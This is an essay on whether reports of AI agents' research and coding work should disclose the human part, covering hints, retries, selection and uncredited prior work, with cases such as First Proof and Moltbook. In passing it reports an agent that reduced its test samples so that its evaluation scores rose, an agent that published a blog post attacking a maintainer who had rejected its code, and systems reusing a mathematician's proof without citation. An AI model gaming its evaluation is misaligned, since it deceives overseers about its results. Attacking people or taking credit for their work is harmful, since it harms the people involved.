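# Should AI agents disclose which parts of their work humans did?

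## Where people enter an agent's work

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and deciding for itself what to do next. Most current agents run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Agents now prove theorems, write software and draft research papers, and people usually take some part in this work by picking the problem, giving hints, fixing what breaks and choosing which result to show. There is no settled convention yet on whether the published account of such work should say what those people did, who should provide that information, or how anyone could make it accurate.

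A language model by itself only produces text. The *harness* is the program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up the agent, runs it and can interrupt it. The *transcript* is the stored record of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where the operator keeps it, reasoning. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. An agent's account of who did the work is likewise only an output, so someone has to check it against the rest of the record.

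In an invented example, a mathematician asks an agent to prove a lemma, a small theorem she needs for a larger one, and the agent reports, "I proved the lemma." The run took 40 steps. At step 12 she suggested a substitution that replaced an awkward expression with one that was easier to handle. At step 25 a long computation crashed and she restarted it. She ran the agent three times in all, kept the best proof, and rewrote the introduction.

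### Before the run

The mathematician's first contribution was choosing which lemma to prove. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) lists what a person supplies before the paper's research agent starts: a question with criteria for judging the answer, the software, data and computing power, and any earlier work, including approaches that failed. The agent asks clarifying questions and drafts a plan, and the person approves it. The agent also works from an instruction file with ten general rules, each of which the team wrote after watching an agent go wrong. One rule forbids changing the evaluation, because an agent had cut the number of test samples to save time and its scores had happened to improve.

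Their longest session ran for over twenty hours without human intervention, and the agent documented more than 40 experiments on a method for training language models. "Without human intervention" is accurate for those hours, but people had supplied the question, the existing code and the ten rules beforehand. The harness matters in the same way because, as Anthropic points out, anyone who tests an agent tests the harness and the model together.

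The person and the agent often each make some of the decisions in such work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A model read each session and attributed every meaningful decision to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). These figures would mostly leave out decisions people made before opening a session, because the model worked from the session itself.

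*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a language model whose developers documented their own use of agents, further distinguishes between proposing an option and selecting it. People made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters and in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope. In 55.4% of the decisions about methods and parameters, an AI proposed the option and a person selected it, so either could fairly be described as having chosen it.

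### During the run

A *hint* is information from outside the agent that makes the answer easier to find. An *operator intervention* is any human act during a run that changes what the agent does next. The substitution at step 12 is both. The restart at step 25 is an intervention but not a hint, because it carries no information about the mathematics. A clue in the opening prompt is a hint, but a count of interventions would not include it.

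Both of the mathematician's acts are ordinary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 human interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In 32%, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users around 9%. Claude also stopped on its own, most often (35% of such stops) to offer a choice between approaches, and a person who answers steers the run without interrupting it.

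*Atria Dawn* asked participants to recall the most consequential difficulty in each task. Of 588 difficulties with a recorded response, 76.0% were resolved after human intervention, and agents recovered on their own in 23.0%. People added context or clarified requirements in 35.2% of cases and diagnosed the problem or changed the method in 34.7%. They edited part of the work themselves in only 3.2%, and took it over in 0.7%. These are recollections of one difficulty per task, so they don't measure the human share of the whole. They do suggest that this share is easy to overlook, because most of the help was information, which leaves no visibly human-written passage in the finished product.

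A low number of human acts is also weak evidence that the human contribution was small. In the same project, the median participant's agents took 11.0 actions per prompt at the start of a four-week period and 28.5 at the end. *Atria Dawn* warns against reading this rise as growing autonomy, because each human judgment now affects more of the agent's work.

Unaided runs are nevertheless becoming more common. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's November estimates for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents completed 35% of them without human intervention in October, up from 13%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, gives a figure for only the successful tasks of that length. More than half of those over the preceding six months had involved at least one intervention. Neither figure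 can be calculated from the other, because the remaining 65% in October includes both failures and successes that had help.

Some systems are designed to accept human hints. *MechMath Agent Team* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of cooperating agents for mathematical research, directed by a central program called the Orchestrator. When the system gets stuck, it writes a progress note recording what it has established, where it is blocked, and the background a reader needs. A mathematician can reply with direct instructions or annotate the note. The Orchestrator then uses these hints to update its task list and resumes where it stopped.

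Two interventions from a project on multiplying sparse polynomials, which have few nonzero terms, show how different such hints can be. In the first, a mathematician caught a mistake in the agent's use of soft-O notation, which states running times without logarithmic factors. The notation allows *n* log *n* to be shortened to Õ(*n*), and the agent had by false analogy shortened *m* log *n* to Õ(*m*), which fails in general because *n* may be far larger than *m*. The agent corrected the derivation and stored the right rule for later proofs. In the second, the mathematician suggested a strategy for proving the theorem for finite fields, which was to derive it from the case of integer coefficients, and the agent proved the lemmas this required.

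The stored rule complicates any tally. A later proof may benefit from the mathematician's correction although nobody touches that later run.

Cao and colleagues' table of 11 solved problems has a yes-or-no column for human participation, which marks four as having had none. The column doesn't distinguish between repairing notation and proposing a strategy, and a "no" doesn't mean that the system chose the problem itself. One of the four was the open question of whether every nonnegative integer is the sum of a triangular, a pentagonal and a heptagonal number. People set the question, and the system used 137 subagents to find the proof.

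### After the run

*Selection* means that a person chooses which of several agent outputs to publish. This can make the agent look more reliable than it is. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which testers call pass@k. An agent that proves the lemma one time in five has a 49% chance of proving it at least once in three runs. If it succeeds one time in two, the chance is 87.5%. Selection doesn't make the published proof any less correct, but a reader can learn very little from that proof about how often the agent succeeds.

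Selection can also take skill. Picking a correct proof requires only extra runs when a computer can check every one, but someone has to recognise a good essay or a good proof written in ordinary prose. The mathematician who kept "the best" of three proofs used that kind of judgment.

Zimmer and colleagues leave the separate job of checking to the researcher, who verifies that the result is correct and original, decides what merits publication and adds interpretation. Checking is also hard to see from outside. Anthropic notes that when an agent appears autonomous in the company's data, people may still review its work later, where the company cannot observe them.

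Editing is the last stage where people enter, and the text and the corrections to it may come from different sources. In *Atria Dawn*, 354 of 627 main AI outputs went through substantive revision. The AI made the revisions after human feedback in 75.4% of those cases, and a person edited directly in 19.2%. An agent can therefore write every sentence of a text that a reader's objections helped shape. The mathematician, by contrast, rewrote the introduction directly, and an introduction is usually where a paper explains why the result matters.

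### Help from tools and other models

Some of the help agents get during a run comes from software rather than people. MechMath's agents search the mathematical literature, run symbolic algebra and send fragments of proofs to other language models for blind checking. They also use Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can verify every step. A report that leaves out a search engine or a second model may be incomplete, particularly if the decisive idea came from one of them.

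Leaving out a person's help is still different from leaving out tool use. The tools are part of the set-up, so another operator with the same harness can call them again, but that operator can't get the substitution suggested by a mathematician who happened to be watching at step 12. The distinction isn't always clear. A search may turn up a page where someone had already solved the problem, which is human work but not the operator's. If the mathematician had copied her substitution from another chatbot, the idea would have come from a machine, though she decided to pass it on. An accurate account would record where an idea came from separately from who supplied it.

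### What "I proved the lemma" leaves out

Set against the record of the run, the sentence omits the following:

- A person chose the problem, so the result is no evidence that the agent can find a lemma worth proving.
- The substitution came from her. If it was the hard part, the agent's share was to carry out someone else's idea.
- The computation crashed at step 25, and the run continued because somebody was there to restart it.
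- There were two other runs, whose proofs she judged inferior or wrong.
- She wrote the introduction in its final form.

It also leaves out the harness, the tools and whoever checked the proof, but it isn't plainly false, because the agent did produce a proof. Mathematicians say "I proved it" about problems that other people posed. Few would thank the technician who restarted a server, though most would thank a colleague for the substitution. The substitution and the discarded runs are the serious omissions, because the first bears on where the idea came from and the second on how reliable the agent is.

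*Overclaiming* means crediting an agent with more than it did, whether the agent or someone speaking for it makes the claim. If "I proved" implies "without essential help", the agent's sentence overclaims. *Underclaiming* means crediting the agent with less than it did. The agent would underclaim if it credited the mathematician with the whole strategy when she had supplied one substitution. She would also underclaim for the agent if she published the proof as her own.

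The agent, the operator and the publisher could each correct the record, but they have different information. The agent had the hint in its input, but may no longer have it by step 40. Zimmer and colleagues found that information an agent keeps only in its context window, the text a model can take in at once, disappears when the harness compacts or clears that window. The agent in the kept run would also ordinarily have no information about the other two runs, or about an introduction that someone rewrote after it had stopped. The operator was present for all five acts, though she may remember them imperfectly or have reasons to play them down. The publisher, meaning the journal, company or website that presents the result to readers, knows what the operator passes on. When a company announces a result from its own model, it is both operator and publisher, and outsiders depend on it for all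 their information about the human work. Such announcements have already led to public disputes over omitted human work.

Readers need a *contribution statement* from these parties, an account of who or what did which part, published with the result. Several formats for one exist. Most current rules are instead about disclosing the use of AI, so that nobody takes credit for a machine's work; in the terms above, they guard against underclaiming. Disclosure of human work guards against overclaiming, and the older rule can't simply be reused for it. Someone who used a chatbot to draft a paper knows it and can say so, but an agent may have no way of knowing that it was the best of three. The mathematician could comply with a rule on AI use by stating that an agent had produced the proof, and still leave out every item on the list.

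## How human work drops out of the account

The two most serious omissions in the invented example, the hint and the discarded runs, have counterparts in real announcements. Human work has also been left out in ways the example didn't include. An agent can reuse earlier research without credit, a company can pay people to do what it advertises as automated, and a person can act through an account that readers take for an agent's. In several of these cases, the people responsible disclosed part of the human role themselves, and the dispute was over the rest.

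### Hints and retries

In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own unpublished research on 5 February 2026 and gave anyone a week to try them on AI systems. They wanted to know how such systems perform "on their own, without an expert in the loop". They asked participants to share complete transcripts if they could. In their own tests they gave each system one attempt with no follow-up, though they expected further exchanges to produce better answers.

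*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) quotes the rule on autonomy from the project's website. The rule barred a system from relying on people for "any mathematical idea or content", or for help in isolating the core of the problem.

OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems as the deadline passed. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that the company's models had worked with "expert feedback" from mathematicians, and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI gave a fuller account six days later in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and lowered the number to five because the proof of problem 2 had turned out to be wrong.

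OpenAI described its role as "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also managed an exchange between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

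The model was still in training that week. James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, recalled that it could solve problems 9 and 10 when he first tried it, later solved problem 6, and solved problem 4 two days after that. "The model" was therefore a series of versions, and a person could pass a strategy from an earlier version to a later one by suggesting it.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, objected in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026) that by OpenAI's own admission the solutions involved "undisclosed human guidance", and pointed to a post by Pachocki. OpenAI had said that people helped, but it had not published a record of who suggested what, and for which problem. It did add an appendix of prompts to its preprint, which it described as simulating its manual interactions with the models. These prompts can illustrate the kind of help people gave,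 but they don't show which of the five proofs received it.

The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reported that the researchers had not kept clear records of the transcripts. It also reported that OpenAI had since found a technique that it expected to give similar results without human intervention, but had tried it on only one of the proofs. In its defence, the company said that this had been a "fast sprint", less clean than a properly controlled evaluation, and that it wanted to discuss a more rigorous one with the organisers.

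In a preface to Tamara Kolda's guest post, *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the blog's editor called the human input to OpenAI's work "strictly against the rules". But the organisers, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), wrote in *First Proof Second Batch* that they had not enforced any rules on how people took part in the first round, and they listed the autonomy of that round's systems as "Not verified".

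DeepMind's own team found the rule hard to apply in borderline cases. Feng and colleagues considered a case where a reviewer asks an AI to clarify a technical point and the AI then makes its argument more rigorous. They thought the result could still count as autonomous if the full transcript were public and observers agreed that the request contained no mathematics. They added that only an expert would know which point to ask about. They also thought the rules allowed picking the best of several attempts, but that doing so offered "a potentially huge performance advantage" unrelated to the AI's ability.

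On that reading, a proof that depended on a strategy suggested by OpenAI's staff would probably fail the rule. A proof that someone had asked the model to expand might pass, but only if a transcript showed what the request said. Choosing the best attempt did not break any stated rule. Some of OpenAI's five proofs may have had no human help, but readers cannot tell which.

DeepMind's run was much easier to inspect. The team pasted the problems verbatim into Aletheia, its agent for mathematical research, then used a fixed prompt to have another model check each proof, repair minor flaws and put the result into publishable form. Feng and colleagues reported "absolutely no human intervention" in generating the solutions, and said they had not even asked the agent to explain points they didn't understand. They published the raw prompts and outputs. By majority expert opinion, Aletheia solved six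 of the ten problems, though two of the seven experts consulted on problem 8 disagreed.

Selection still played a part. DeepMind ran two versions of the agent on different underlying models and counted the better answer to each problem. One version correctly proved four problems (2, 5, 9 and 10) and the other five (2, 7, 8, 9 and 10), for a combined total of six. The team also designated a preferred answer for each problem, and admitted that it drew on its own expertise to do so. Before the deadline, it had wrongly guessed that the agent's proof of problem 7 was incorrect, and it changed its mind only after a closer look.

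The usual summary of the round, that DeepMind solved six problems and OpenAI five, is weak evidence of which model was better. DeepMind gained at least one problem by having a second agent to choose from, and OpenAI's score reflects an unknown amount of human advice.

The gap between the companies and everyone else was larger. In *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Howlett (2026) counted eight problems that the two companies together had at least partly solved, compared with three for the public. He suggested that the companies might have better unreleased models, better harnesses, or undisclosed input from mathematicians. Nobody could tell these explanations apart afterwards, which is partly why the organisers ran all the tests themselves in the second round.

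### Selection

The AI Scientist is a system that proposes ideas for machine-learning research, writes and runs the experiments, and drafts the paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes how the team submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start. The other two manuscripts fell short of the threshold.

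People gave the system the workshop's theme and "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage", but nobody edited the ideas, code or text. They chose the three final manuscripts by asking whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code implemented the idea correctly and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right. The code check was technical work, and it screened out incorrect implementations, which Lu and colleagues list among the system's common failures. The abstract includes the workshop's 70% acceptance rate, but only the body of the paper mentions the filtering.

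They defend the filtering there. Without it, they write, the system would still have produced the same papers in the same final form, along with others, at a greater total cost. This is a good response to the suspicion that people secretly wrote the successful paper, but it doesn't show how often the system succeeds. As with the lemma, if one run in five succeeds, a person who can pick from three runs has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of having something to show.

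Filtering at every stage can help more than choosing at the end. Suppose a system has three stages (idea, experiment and write-up), each of which succeeds half the time. A single run succeeds at all three 12.5% of the time, and three complete runs produce at least one success 33% of the time. If a person instead generates three versions at each stage and carries a good one forward, the chance of success is 0.875³, or about 67%. Both procedures run nine stages in total, so the improvement comes entirely from the person's judgment at each stage. Matching it with complete runs would take eight or nine of them, and somebody would still have to find the good paper among the results. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the person always recognises a good one, so real gains would be smaller.

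Autoscience, a start-up, made a similar claim in 2025 for its research agent Carl, whose short papers had passed peer review for workshops at the same conference. The company said its staff told Carl to continue or stop at certain steps, checked the citations and formatting, and pasted in text from models that Carl could not reach automatically. It also said that the signals to continue or stop saved computing costs and did not shape the content of the research. That may be true of any one paper, since a signal to continue adds no scientific idea. But across many projects, the person who gives the signals decides which papers get finished, so the share of Carl's papers that reviewers accept depends partly on that person's judgment.

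This omission is fairly easy to fix, because a reader mainly needs to know how many attempts there were and how people chose among them. Feng and colleagues reported both for Aletheia's work on a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, partly because people tend to report only successes in public. They ran the agent on the 700 problems then marked as open, and it returned 212 candidate solutions. Mathematicians could mark 200 of these as right or wrong. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Several of the 13 were already in the literature, which left four problems that Aletheia had newly solved in whole or in part. Announcing only those four would have been accurate but would have given a very different impression of the agent.

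OpenAI also reported how many problems it had tried when it released results in October 2026 on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the 372. Readers can calculate that around 9% of the problems led to a published result, but for most of those results they can't see what people told the model at the start.

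### Earlier human work

An agent can also draw on the work of people who took no part in the run and may not know about it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and discovered an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery behind modern gene editing. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (CNN, October 2026) reported an objection from Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. A team there had shared unpublished work with Claude, and he called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding".

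Claude might have learned of the Copenhagen work from the team's conversations, or someone at Anthropic might have seen them. According to *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026), Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had steered the search further than Anthropic suggested, a possibility the company's denials don't address.

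The two groups may also have found the same thing independently, as scientists often do when they search the same databases. A full record of the instructions that Anthropic's staff gave the agents would help show whether the staff steered them, but it would be less useful for finding out what the model had learned beforehand.

The evidence of borrowing is much stronger in mathematics, because referees could compare the agents' proofs with published ones. In First Proof's second round, problem 2 came from Richard Schwartz, a geometer at Brown University, who had already published a solution to a similar problem. Three of the four AI systems solved the new problem, all by adapting his earlier proof. Abouzaid and colleagues report that one solution followed his paper line by line in places. It used his terms ("T-patterns", "bends") and his labels (B, T, D and H) but never cited him. A second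 solution reused the labels and cited two older papers on the subject but not his. The third cited him only as background to a different part of the argument.

The organisers wrote that a human who submitted such a solution would have been accused of plagiarism. All three still passed with "minor revisions", because the referees gave most weight to correctness and missing citations are easy to add. This is defensible as a test of whether the mathematics was right, but a reader who sees only the number of problems solved will credit the systems with a method that Schwartz devised.

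Referees flagged missing or faulty references in more than half of the 39 solutions. On problem 1, they thought two systems had probably encountered a technique by a mathematician named Turetsky, though neither cited him. They suspected this partly because the title of his paper shared keywords with the problem, but they couldn't be sure, so they made the criticism conditional. The systems could fetch papers during the test, and their underlying models may also have been trained on the same papers.

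Even a specialist can have trouble tracing uncredited work. Kolda contributed problem 10 to the first round, and two AI systems solved it in her team's tests. Both used a published technique that was not in her own solution, and neither cited a source. She became suspicious only because the two answers were similar, and she had to find the source herself. If she had seen only one answer, she might have thought the technique originated with the AI system.

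Feng and colleagues use "subconscious plagiarism" for the general danger that a model reproduces something from its training without attribution. The issue came up in their study of the Erdős problems. For four problems, Aletheia had found a correct solution and people later discovered an earlier one in the literature. The team searched the agent's reasoning logs, saw no sign that it had copied the published solutions, and classed the four as independent rediscoveries. They conceded that the model might still have taken in the solutions indirectly, through another source or during training.

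A transcript would show a hint that someone typed at step 12 and, usually, a paper that the agent opened. It can't show where a model acquired an idea before the run began, so an honest operator with perfect records could still publish an incomplete account. A machine-checked proof doesn't help either, because the checker tests only whether the argument is valid. Someone has to search the literature to find where the idea came from.

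Agents can do some of that searching themselves. In its third round, First Proof had referees grade attribution, among other things. First Proof (2026) reported in October that 4 of the 10 solutions by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had adequate citations, compared with 7 of 10 by ProofCouncil, a harness that runs on the same model. The organisers judged that leading models now cite the literature substantially better than before. Since the harness did better than the model alone, at least some of the missing credit must be recoverable with more effort.

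Asking for a source for every idea would be unreasonable, because human mathematicians also absorb techniques and forget where they learned them, and nobody cites a textbook for long division. Schwartz's complaint is much stronger, because the solutions shared his particular notation as well as his strategy.

### Human labour sold as AI

In the examples so far, the AI did much of the work and people helped it. US authorities have also taken action against two companies that, they say, presented work as automated when hired workers did most or nearly all of it.

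Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a product that took spoken orders at restaurant drive-throughs. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices what companies tell investors, issued an order against it. The SEC found that Presto had claimed the product eliminated the need for human order-taking, when the vast majority of orders had required human intervention. It also found that Presto had not disclosed that another company owned and operated the speech recognition in the units it first deployed. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to stop such violations and imposed no fine.

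The second case concerns Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete purchases on any retail site with one tap. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC filed a parallel civil suit. According to the indictment, he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI could complete purchases without human intervention except in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. They also allege that he hid the rate from investors and told staff to do the same. The indictment does not prove these allegations.

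A customer might not have noticed whether a person or software typed in the details, since the burger order was right or the shoes arrived either way. Investors had more reason to care, because software can handle a thousand extra orders at little cost, while a company that relies on people has to pay someone to process each one. Similarly, a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who supplied the key idea, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the agent for the next proof needs to know who did.

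The alleged claim about Nate also shows why a general admission of human help may tell readers very little. According to prosecutors, investors heard that people handled unusual cases. That would have been accurate if people had handled 2% of orders, but it was badly misleading if they handled nearly all of them. OpenAI's phrase "limited human supervision" has a similar weakness, although nobody has accused OpenAI of anything comparable over First Proof. Without a count or a transcript, readers have to guess what "limited" means.

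### People behind agent accounts

People sometimes have a motive to present their own words or decisions as an agent's. Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network where AI agents were supposed to do all the posting while people watched. Posts in which agents seemed to found religions or declare hostility to humanity soon drew worldwide attention. The security company Wiz gained access to the site's poorly protected database and found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents. It also found that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script.

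Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tried to use timing to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts that people prompted. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a harness that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check for tasks. An agent left to itself should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it in between will disturb the pattern. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. A low value suggests that the agent was following its own schedule, and a high value suggests that somebody was intervening.

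Li traced six of the site's viral episodes to the accounts that started them and found none that was clearly autonomous. Three had the irregular timing that suggests human involvement, one was mixed, and two had posted too little to classify. After the site went down for 44 hours, the accounts Li had classed as human-influenced were the first to return, which fits the idea that people were attending to them.

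Irregular timing is indirect evidence. It may show that a person prompted an agent, but not what the prompt asked for, and "post something interesting" is a much smaller contribution than a dictated manifesto. The result still undermines the most dramatic reading of those posts, that machines had spontaneously developed such ideas among themselves. That reading depended on nobody being behind the accounts, which Li could not establish in any of the six episodes.

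The following month, an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the project requires a human who understands and takes responsibility for each contribution. The agent's account then published a blog post that attacked him by name, accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

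Readers disagreed about whether an agent had done this unprompted. The operator later came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment. The operator said they had sent the agent only short messages, had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it appeared. The operator also shared the agent's personality file, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. Shambaugh thought it more likely than not that the agent had acted without instruction, but he couldn't rule out that a person had directed it.

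OpenAI had a reason to make the human part in its proofs look small, because that made its model look more capable. Rathbun's operator had a different reason, since the operator seems less to blame if the agent thought up more of the attack on its own. Even if the operator's account is true, a person gave the agent a way to publish, gave it a combative personality and left it running unsupervised. Saying "the agent wrote it" would then be accurate about the text but would leave out decisions that made the attack possible. Checking the rest of the account would require the full transcript, which an operator who wants to stay anonymous has little reason to publish.

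## Reasons for and against a duty to disclose, and who owes it

Every report leaves out most of what happened, and a mathematician who forgets to mention a restart has not done what prosecutors say Nate's founder did. Whether anyone has a duty to mention the human part depends on what readers use the account for. They may want to judge how capable the agent is, find out who is responsible for errors, give people credit, or decide how much to leave to the agent next time. Each use is a reason for disclosure, but the reasons don't all support the same duty.

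### Judging what the agent can do

The argument from capability is that readers treat a result an agent reached alone as evidence of its ability, and the same result is weaker evidence if a human helped. Readers usually can't discover the help themselves, so they will be left with a mistaken belief about the agent's ability unless whoever publishes the result tells them.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the mistake can be. Say a reader thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong agent proves lemmas of a certain kind in 50% of attempts and a weak one in 5%. A success on a single attempt is ten times as likely to come from a strong agent, so the reader should be 91% confident that the agent is strong. If a person supplied the key substitution, the success rates might instead be 90% and 60%. The success is then only 1.5 times as likely to come from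 a strong agent, and the reader's confidence should be 60%. Picking a success from three unaided runs would lower confidence only to 86%, but picking one from fifty would lower it to 52%, close to the initial 50%.

Readers probably can't find out for themselves which parts humans did. Feng and colleagues point out that only a handful of mathematicians may be able to evaluate a given solution, while claims about AI mathematics often spread through social media. Promoters of AI have an obvious incentive to exaggerate. Mathematicians have also acquired a "somewhat perverse incentive" to overstate the AI's part in their own work, because it brings publicity. The team consulted mathematicians outside the project, and transparency about the AI's role was one of those mathematicians' main concerns.

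Readers could protect themselves by assuming that every announcement leaves out some human help, and many probably do. But this assumption also penalises operators whose agents did work alone, because readers can't tell those runs from the others. Honest operators therefore have their own reason to want a disclosure rule.

The argument doesn't apply to someone who only needs the lemma for a theorem of their own, because a correct proof is enough for them. It supports a duty to disclose when a paper makes claims about agents, and the duty is much weaker when a paper makes no such claims.

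### Answering for errors

If a proof in a paper turns out to be wrong, someone has to correct it. A reader who finds the mistake needs to know whom to contact, but one person who vouches for the whole paper is enough. The need for corrections therefore only partly supports advocates of disclosure, who can argue that readers must know who did what.

A fuller record is useful when someone finds an error. Suppose the mathematician's substitution fails when a certain variable is zero. If readers learn from the report only that an agent proved the lemma, they will blame the agent's algebra, and the mathematician may suggest the same substitution to the next agent. In a system like MechMath, which stores human corrections as rules, one mistaken correction could affect many later proofs.

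This is a reason to keep the transcript and make it available when something goes wrong, but it doesn't require a breakdown of the work with every published result.

### Giving people credit

A person who supplies an important idea deserves recognition for it, and a report that credits the idea to an agent withholds that recognition. In the second round of First Proof, for example, the AI systems reused Schwartz's method in solutions he had no part in writing.

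The argument is much weaker when the uncredited person is the one publishing. The mathematician can give up credit for her own substitution, as a supervisor may leave their name off a student's paper. If credit were the only consideration, she would do nothing wrong by saying that the agent had found it.

But she may gain from letting the agent take credit for her work. Given the incentive that Feng and colleagues describe, she could give up a little credit and get much more attention in return. Her consent settles her own claim to credit, but readers still overestimate the agent. Credit therefore strengthens the duty to disclose mainly when other people did the work, such as colleagues, contractors or people who wrote earlier papers. Contributors who don't want publicity can stay anonymous, since disclosing that a person supplied a step doesn't require naming them.

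### Relying on the agent next time

A company that wants to leave the same agent running overnight needs to know which kinds of help it would have to provide. The restart at step 25 does not affect the quality of the proof, but an overnight run would have stopped there with nobody present to restart it. An expert in the same branch of mathematics might worry less about the substitution, because they could supply similar hints. A description of the help is therefore more useful to these readers than a single grade for autonomy, because they can compare it with their own circumstances.

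This argument is weak because it assumes that one published result can predict the next. Feng and colleagues warn that success on research-level problems is rare. Several of their papers came from unplanned successes in a wider testing effort, in which the AI made no progress on most problems. They add that a good intuition for what the agent can do may be important for finding the cases where it succeeds.

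Systematic tests would help users more than any number of well-documented successes. But many users see only the announcement, and they need information like this warning. If they know that experts chose a promising problem, they will expect less from the agent on a problem chosen at random.

### Confidential, trivial and ordinary help

Operators sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. A prompt may contain a client's data or an unpublished theorem, and the harness may be a company's main product. But an operator can usually describe the kind of help without revealing its content. "A mathematician suggested the strategy for two of the five proofs" reveals neither the strategy nor the harness. If even the existence of the help is confidential, the operator can leave it out without calling the run autonomous, a claim that the omitted facts would contradict and that confidentiality can't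 justify.

Another objection is that complete lists of human contributions would take a lot of work to compile and would be mostly trivial. A long session can involve hundreds of approvals, clarifications and restarts. Few people would read such a list, so a decisive hint at item 212 would be almost as well hidden as if the operator had left it out.

This is a good objection to complete lists, but not to a short statement backed by a stored transcript. Feng and colleagues made a similar judgment about the Erdős problems. They mentioned that people had corrected minor inaccuracies in some of the solutions, but they still treated the results as essentially autonomous.

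Human authors don't report every helpful conversation, so it may seem unfair to expect more when an agent is involved. But mathematicians usually acknowledge a conversation that supplied a missing step. Feng and colleagues describe a group of computer scientists whose result depended on a statement about numbers that they couldn't prove. The group asked number theorists for help, and the problem eventually reached Carlo Pagano, who found a way to prove the bound they needed and became a co-author.

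Readers of mathematics also know from long experience what "we proved" leaves out, such as conversations with colleagues and failed attempts. They have no comparable experience with "the agent proved", though that could change. If readers came to assume that operators give hints unless they say otherwise, silence about a hint would mislead fewer people, and it would be up to anyone whose agent worked unaided to say so.

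### If only people can be accountable

Journals and conferences generally reserve authorship for people. Feng and colleagues did the same in the papers that came out of their work with Aletheia. People wrote the final versions from the agent's outputs, even where its contribution would traditionally have earned co-authorship. The main reason was that an author is accountable for everything in a paper, including the mathematics and the accuracy of attributions, and the team held that only humans can bear this responsibility.

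Someone might argue that if a human author answers for the whole paper, readers have no reason to care which parts an agent produced.

A byline identifies who vouches for the work, which may not be the person or system that had the ideas. One of the papers, which calculates constants in arithmetic geometry called eigenweights, has a single human author, Tony Feng, although the team says AI generated all of its mathematical content. A reader who saw only the byline would underestimate the AI's contribution. In the invented example, a reader who knew only that "an agent proved the lemma" would overestimate the agent's. Both readers need a separate account of who did what.

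The accountability principle also gives authors a reason to find out who contributed what. An author who promises that the attributions are accurate has to know which ideas came from the agent, which came from a colleague, and which the agent may have taken from the literature.

### The cost in trust

Disclosure might make people trust good work less. The best-known evidence concerns the reverse case, in which people disclose their use of AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). The tasks ranged from communications and analytics to art, and participants judged supervisors, subordinates and professors, among others. In all 13 experiments, participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less than those who didn't.

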